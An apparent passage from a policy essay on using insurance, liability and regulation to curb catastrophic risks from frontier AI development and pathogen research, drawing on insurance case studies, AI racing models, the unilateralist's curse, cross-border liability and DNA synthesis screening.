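
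Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that such cases are less typical than they seem. An insurer that pays for safety research cannot keep its rivals from using the results, and one that makes heavy demands may lose the client to a less demanding competitor. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win business. They have also encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information, because insurers want to reduce the claims they pay, which can fall even if harm does not. Excluding a danger from the policy is often the cheapest way to reduce claims.

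### Evidence from cars, fuel tanks, hackers and reactors

Studies of car insurance support both sides. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia, in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (2004), compared American states from 1970 to 1998, a period in which some made insurance compulsory. Traffic deaths rose by about 2% for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers. This is moral hazard, and it occurred even though insurers commonly raise premiums after an accident.

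Insurers make their clients safer when they monitor them more closely. Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied a large American insurer that offered new customers a discount for plugging a device into their car that recorded their driving. *Buying Data from Consumers* (2021) found that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer was monitoring them. These drivers had volunteered, so the effect on other drivers might differ.

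Car insurers have also pushed for safer cars. They fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crashes new models and publishes the results. According to the institute, drivers of cars with a good rating in one of its frontal tests are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with a poor rating. When the government repealed a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts, insurers sued, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled the repeal unlawful. By acting together, insurers avoided the problem Abraham and Schwarcz describe, in which each insurer waits for another to pay for safety.

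The clearest evidence that insurers make their clients safer comes from petrol stations. Owners of underground fuel tanks in the United States have to show that they can pay for leaks. Many states set up public funds that charged everyone much the same, whereas private insurers charge more for an old tank or one with poor leak protection. When Michigan closed its fund in the 1990s, owners turned to private insurers. Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White followed individual stations over 14 years for *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011) and found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

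The tanks were close to an ideal case for an insurer. Leaks were common enough to show which tanks were dangerous, anyone could check a tank's age and design, and the policies could cover most of the clean-up. None of these conditions holds for a disaster that has never happened.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, and probably a closer one for AI. For *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies* (2019), Sasha Romanosky and colleagues read policies and price schedules that insurers had filed with American state regulators. They found that some insurers had too little data of their own and based their prices partly on competitors' prices. Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a break-in, lawyers often took charge of the investigation and told the technical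 experts not to write a full report, in case the victims' lawyers obtained it. This limited what the company and its insurer could learn from the attack.

Cyber insurers became stricter after a wave of ransomware claims around 2020. Many began to require that their clients' employees confirm their identity in a second way when they log in, such as with a code from a phone. The requirement is sensible, but its effect is harder to measure than that of Michigan's reform because attackers were changing their methods at the same time.

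Insurers and safety inspectors cooperate most closely in nuclear power, where the industry's mutual insurer works with the institute that inspects its plants. The commercial insurance pool also holds back part of each premium and returns it about ten years later if claims have been low. But every American operator has belonged to the same system under the same regulator. Without a group of similar uninsured reactors for comparison, nobody can say how much insurers contributed to the good safety record since Three Mile Island.

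### Applying the conditions to AI and pathogens

Trout tries to explain this mixed record with a two-step test. First, insurance can reduce harm only where something already makes people too careless, such as limited assets, competition, overconfidence or the hope of a government rescue. Second, whether it does depends on the client, the type of risk, the type of insurer and the market structure. The table applies the main conditions to frontier AI (his own example) and to laboratories that work with potential pandemic pathogens.

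| Condition | Frontier AI developers | Pathogen laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| The client cannot pay for the worst harm | Yes, though the richest could pay over $100 billion | Yes, and most could pay far less |
| Competition discourages care | Strongly, because the leader may win the market | Somewhat, because scientists race to publish |
| The client underestimates the risk | Plausible in a young industry with optimistic founders | Plausible, but experts disagree about the true risk |
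| The client expects a government rescue | Perhaps, if the industry becomes too big to fail | Often, since many laboratories are public |
| The insurer can see the precautions | Only with access to internal records and staff | Mostly, through equipment and procedures |
| The risk changes slowly | No, new models appear within months | Fairly, though each new experiment differs |
| Claims are frequent enough to teach the insurer | For small incidents only | For staff infections only |
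| The market can support a demanding insurer | Yes, if a few rich clients have to use the same one | Doubtful, with few clients and small budgets |

Both fields pass the first step easily, AI more clearly because competition and optimism push in the same direction. The second step is harder for both. An insurer could judge a laboratory's safety fairly well but would earn little from doing so. Frontier developers could afford large premiums, but their insurers would have to learn about each new model almost from the beginning.

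The liability rule also affects what an insurer asks of its clients. Under negligence, an insurer can save money by helping a client look careful in court, which is how lawyers came to run investigations of cyberattacks. Under strict liability, proof of care is no defence, so the insurer has more to gain from preventing the accident. Trout finds that strict or exclusive liability works best with regulation by insurance for this industry and others. Even then, an insurer and its client would both be better off if nobody could trace the harm to the client's model.

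Insurers' losses are also limited. An insurer that has sold a $2 billion policy against a 1-in-1,000 disaster expects to pay out $2 million a year. Halving the risk would save it $1 million a year, so it will not spend more than that on inspectors. If the disaster would do $1 trillion of harm, the same reduction is worth $500 million a year to society. The insurer undervalues inspections, just as its client undervalues precautions, because neither can lose more than a small part of the total.

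A cap on liability can leave an insurer little reason to inspect pathogen laboratories. On Gryphon's lowest estimate, an insurer protected by a $10 billion cap would expect to pay out $11,000 a year for each project. A thorough yearly inspection might cost many times that, so the insurer would do better to charge a flat premium and inspect nobody. A regulator concerned with the full expected harm of $44 million a year would inspect the laboratories.

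## Whether a scheme reaches rivals, other countries and misusers

A charge or an insurance policy changes the behaviour only of the laboratories and companies it covers. If one AI developer slows down to avoid a charge, a rival abroad may carry on. A terrorist group does not pay premiums or damages. A developer or scientist can also add to the danger through other people's later decisions, and it is hard to charge anyone for that kind of harm.

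### What a developer does to its rivals

When a leading developer reveals that its next model is nearly ready, its rivals have reason to hurry. If they cut their safety tests short, their models pose more risk to the public, and the leader pays for none of that added risk. This is an externality even if the leader's own model is perfectly safe.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

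Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e is 1. Capabilities vary at random between 0 and µ, so skill matters more than cutting corners when µ is high.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth se to it. But it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in that case the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

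se/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, where n is the number of teams, the teams choose complete safety. With µ at 2 and e at 1, two teams would choose complete safety, but five would each choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster.

The paper also gives formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 2, the chances of disaster are:

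| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to make up for it. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. At full enmity, a team that leads by 0.1 can have a safety level of only 0.1, so a close race is extremely dangerous.

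These patterns have exceptions. If enmity is low and skill matters little, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. If skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can also lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took large risks. With µ at 5 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

If the model is roughly right, disclosure laws should distinguish between kinds of information. Rivals learn little from a safety incident report about how soon a company will finish its next model, but they might learn a lot from its latest capability tests.

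*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence that people behave this way. Participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and they also responded to their opponent's latest move. A laboratory game cannot show how a company's board would behave, but the result suggests that people choose unsafe development partly because of their rivals, not only because they like risk.

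In the model, liability for the disaster itself would reduce the risk. Suppose courts could make any team that caused a disaster pay the full value of winning. Repeating the first calculation for five teams at full enmity then gives a safety level of 0.9 instead of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 60% to 10%. However, every team would need to be within a court's reach and still have that much to lose.

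Liability would still not make a company pay for causing others to rush. Weil concedes this in his example of a company whose published model pushes the leading developer to hurry.

That gap matters because rivals often don't pay in full for their own risks, either because they are judgment-proof or because they are in another country. If each rival did pay in full, the gap would matter little, because the rival would lose as much from hurrying as everyone else did.

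### One company's restraint

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to quantify the difference between a race and a common rule. Gan considers three developers in the period after AI can automate the engineering work of AI research but before it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. A catastrophe at one developer ruins all three.

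Gan asks how large a reduction in hazard a developer would demand in return for one more month of delay. For a developer in a race, the answer is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of developers, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning the market, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. The first term contains N because each developer counts only 1/N of the hazard it adds. With Gan's figures the total is 8.3% a month. Under a common rule nobody gains on anyone else and the developers jointly count all of the hazard, so the requirement falls to r, or 0.25%.

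In this example, racing developers finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would extend development to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. If only one developer adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow slightly and the chance would fall to 57%. One developer acting alone therefore achieves about 27% of the risk reduction that the common rule would, which is relevant to Anthropic's decision to adopt a short waiting period on its own.

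These results illustrate a mechanism without measuring the size of its effect. The 75% and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set κ so that the developers would race at the speed the scenario assumes. If the chance of catastrophe in a race is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%. The rule also serves only the developers' joint interests, and one that counted the public's losses would presumably slow development further.

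The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight but sets no limit on the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Gan expects such audits to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race. If every developer raised the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, and further if developers did not respond to the extra safety by racing faster.

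Gan also finds that if every developer published every finding immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule, because nobody could get ahead. In Weil's example, publication speeds up the race because one company publishes while the leader keeps its own work secret and so still has a lead to defend. His case is closer to how companies behave now. Publication would also reach terrorists, and Gan accepts that in practice it is late and partial and reaches foreign rivals.

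### The unilateralist's curse

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a danger that, unlike a race, does not require competitors who want to win. It arises even among people who care only about the common good. If any one of them can act alone, the person who most underestimates the harm will act.

Their clearest historical case is from Australia, where many people could have released wild rabbits but hardly anyone had. In 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two without needing anyone else's agreement. He expected them to do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

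If each of N groups has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful project to be safe, and they judge independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − (1 − p)^N

If ten groups each have an independent 5% chance of error, the chance that at least one errs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. With fifty groups it is 92%. None of these groups is careless, since each is right 19 times out of 20.

The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If all ten relied on one assessment with the same 5% chance of error, the chance that anyone went ahead would also be 5%. A single reviewer no more accurate than the groups can therefore prevent many mistakes, which is a point in favour of a central body over a competitive market. A laboratory that can approach ten funders needs only one of them to underestimate the danger, a problem insurers know as the winner's curse.

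Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. The groups could share their evidence, though this may be unwise if the evidence is itself dangerous. Each could demand a larger expected benefit before acting, because it would be acting alone only if every other group disagreed. They could also vote and follow the majority. In the example, a harmful project would get six or more of the ten votes only about three times in a million.

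Scientists have sometimes managed this kind of restraint. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until February 1975, when a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines.

Obeying existing laws can overcome the unilateralist's curse within a country, but the problem recurs between countries, because the one with the most favourable view of the work is the most likely to permit it. If ten governments each have a 5% chance of wrongly permitting dangerous work, the risk is no lower than if ten laboratories each had a 5% chance of wrongly pursuing it. A good treaty can fail for the same reason. If all ten governments must ratify it, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, it has about a 40% chance of failing.

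Bostrom and colleagues admit that history gives their principle only doubtful support, since much of what we now call progress came from people who defied their colleagues. They discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War though most others with access to them presumably thought he should not. A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, goes further and argues that a general habit of deference would slow progress in nearly every field. It allows for caution over things like weapons technology, but says that people in such fields already understand the harm, so well-meaning individuals add little to the danger.

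The historical argument is strong for ideas and inventions whose failures people can survive and correct, but much weaker for an experiment that could start a pandemic, because one mistake could outweigh a great many successes. Scientists' published estimates of the harm from the bird flu experiments also differ by a factor of tens of millions, and disagreement of this kind makes the curse worse.

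### Private money and work that moves abroad

The American policy of July 2026 on dangerous gain-of-function research works through federal funding. The US government only "strongly encourages" companies and foundations that take no federal money to apply equivalent checks, though failing to do so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds or contracts. According to a footnote in the policy, stopping all such work would take new legislation.

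A university that receives federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research against the policy's definitions, whoever pays for it. If a private donor supports work in one of the dangerous categories, the university must report that work to its main federal funder once a year. But the policy only encourages the university to stop the work, and an experiment could begin and end between two reports. The policy also permits most research done purely on a computer, including designing new organisms, until someone proposes to make one.

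American agencies cannot fund life sciences research in countries of concern, and can fund potentially threatening work in other foreign countries only after assessing whether the institution can oversee it. This keeps them from funding work that moves to a country with weaker oversight, but a foreign government or company can still fund it.

There is little direct evidence on whether dangerous research moves when one country restricts it. Farquhar and colleagues expect many scientists to stay at the leading laboratories, and Weil warns that AI development may shift to countries with weaker rules, but neither offers figures. Switzerland has for years required riskier laboratories to carry insurance, but this is a weak test because the required cover is so small that the premiums would probably not persuade anyone to leave.

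A rule could lose all its benefit if even a few laboratories moved abroad. Suppose ten laboratories create equal risks, and a new charge leads those that stay to halve theirs. Any that leave go to a country where the same work is three times as dangerous. If two leave, the total risk is the same as before the charge, and if three leave it is higher. A pandemic that started abroad would still cross the border, so the first country would remain exposed despite having lost the research.

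A ban would probably drive more of the work it covers abroad than a moderate charge would, because scientists cannot pay to continue under a ban. But a scientist who moves gives up colleagues, equipment and often a career path. AI developers might find it even harder to avoid a large country's rules, since most want to sell there. A government can apply its rules to anyone who sells in its country, but those rules would not cover a model that a foreign company used only internally.

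### Liability across borders

A foreign developer remains liable if it injures people in a country with strict laws, as Weil points out, but the victims may be unable to collect. Suppose a court awards them $10 billion against a company with $200 million of property in that country. Without help from the company's home courts, they would receive 2% of the award. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments.

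Even small cross-border cases can be complicated. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the questions of which country's courts should hear it and which law applied. In a hypothetical example from the paper, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, the local company's responsibility is fairly clear, but the American developer's is unsettled.

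Nuclear power has the most developed rules for accidents that cross borders. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, victims claim from the plant's operator without proving fault, normally in the courts of the country where the accident happened. The Paris system provides at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from the member states together. The Vienna Convention lets each country set its own limits.

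The combined €1.5 billion is a small fraction of the more than $90 billion that the Fukushima accident has cost in damages to the public. Until the late 1980s the two conventions operated separately, so an accident in a member of one did not automatically create liability for damage in a member of the other. China, which has many reactors, belongs to neither convention.

*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* gives reasons to doubt that countries could easily copy the nuclear liability rules for AI. They would have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and which of the many companies behind a product should be liable. High minimum insurance requirements could exclude poorer countries, and rivalry between the United States and China makes any agreement harder. Germany and Austria objected even to the nuclear rules, because they hold only the operator liable when other parties may also have been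 negligent.

The nuclear model would suit pathogen laboratories better in one respect, because a laboratory, like a reactor, stays in one place and has a known operator, so there would be less argument about whom to sue. The claims would be harder to manage, because a pandemic would produce them in nearly every country at once and the courts of one country would have to handle them all.

Liability is hardest to impose on governments. Many are immune from lawsuits, and Weil thinks officials respond more to political pressure than to the prospect of paying damages. A treaty that covered only private companies would leave out state laboratories, and it would be much less effective if governments took over their countries' leading AI developers.

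### Tracing an attack to its source

Deliberate misuse puts another person's decision between the research and the harm. If terrorists release a virus, their victims can rarely get compensation from them. To get it from the scientists who published a method, or the developer of an AI model, the victims would have to show that the attackers used the method or model and that it made a difference.

There may be no evidence linking an attack to the model or research that helped the attacker. A developer that runs a model on its own computers may have records of what users asked. If it releases the model for anyone to download, attackers can remove the safeguards and use the model in private. A published method is even harder to link to an attack, because thousands of people may have read it and other scientists may have been about to discover the same thing.

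Even with good evidence, a developer may not be held liable. Suppose a group had a 4% chance of carrying out an attack without a model's help and a 5% chance with it, and the attack would do $10 billion of harm. The model's help adds $100 million to the expected harm. But if the attack happens, there is only a one in five chance that the help was decisive. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the developer would pay nothing.

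A court could instead award damages in proportion to the probability of causation. The developer would then pay a fifth of the $10 billion if an attack occurred. With a 5% chance of an attack, its expected payment would be $100 million, equal to the expected harm it had added. This would give the right incentive if the developer could pay and the court could estimate both probabilities, though it is hard to see how the court would get those estimates.

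Market-share liability doesn't require victims to identify the source of the harm. American courts used it for a drug that many companies had sold in the same form, because victims could not find out whose product had injured them. Each company paid according to its share of sales. This method works badly when products differ in safety. Suppose one AI developer has 60% of the market and a rival has 40%, but the larger company's safeguards make its model ten times less likely to help an attacker. There is about a 13% chance that an attacker used the larger company's model, yet that company would pay 60% of the damages. Its safeguards would lower its bill only by making attacks rarer overall. Scientific papers have no sales, so a court would have to divide liability some other way.

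A charge paid in advance does not depend on proving what caused a harm, so it could cover a method that someone misused decades later. It would have to be much higher for the first laboratory to publish a method than for the tenth, because the tenth publishes what anyone can already read. The charge would apply only in countries that adopted it. Farquhar and colleagues mention the Australia Group, whose members coordinate export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons, as one possible link between countries. If one member refused an export licence for a dangerous paper, the group's "no undercut" principle might oblige the rest to refuse as well, but it is unclear how the principle applies to research results.

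Another approach is to control something an attacker needs. Someone who wanted to build a virus from a published sequence would probably have to buy synthetic DNA or a machine that makes it. Screening those orders can stop an attack without anyone knowing which paper or AI model inspired it.

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a screening policy for synthetic DNA and RNA, which takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, anyone who receives federal life sciences money will have to buy these materials from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), check who the customer is, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory will have to refuse any job that an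 approved screening system has not authorised. The records could help investigators trace an attacker, but not the research the attacker relied on.

Screening depends on recognising dangerous sequences, and an AI model might design one that resembles nothing on the screening list. NTI therefore wants the government to test screening systems against AI-designed sequences.

Like the policy on gain-of-function research, the policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that screen carefully bear a cost that less careful competitors avoid, and a supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen. Major American suppliers have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could form the basis of such a law. NTI wants their sponsors to combine them so that the rules apply to every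 supplier that sells to American or foreign customers.
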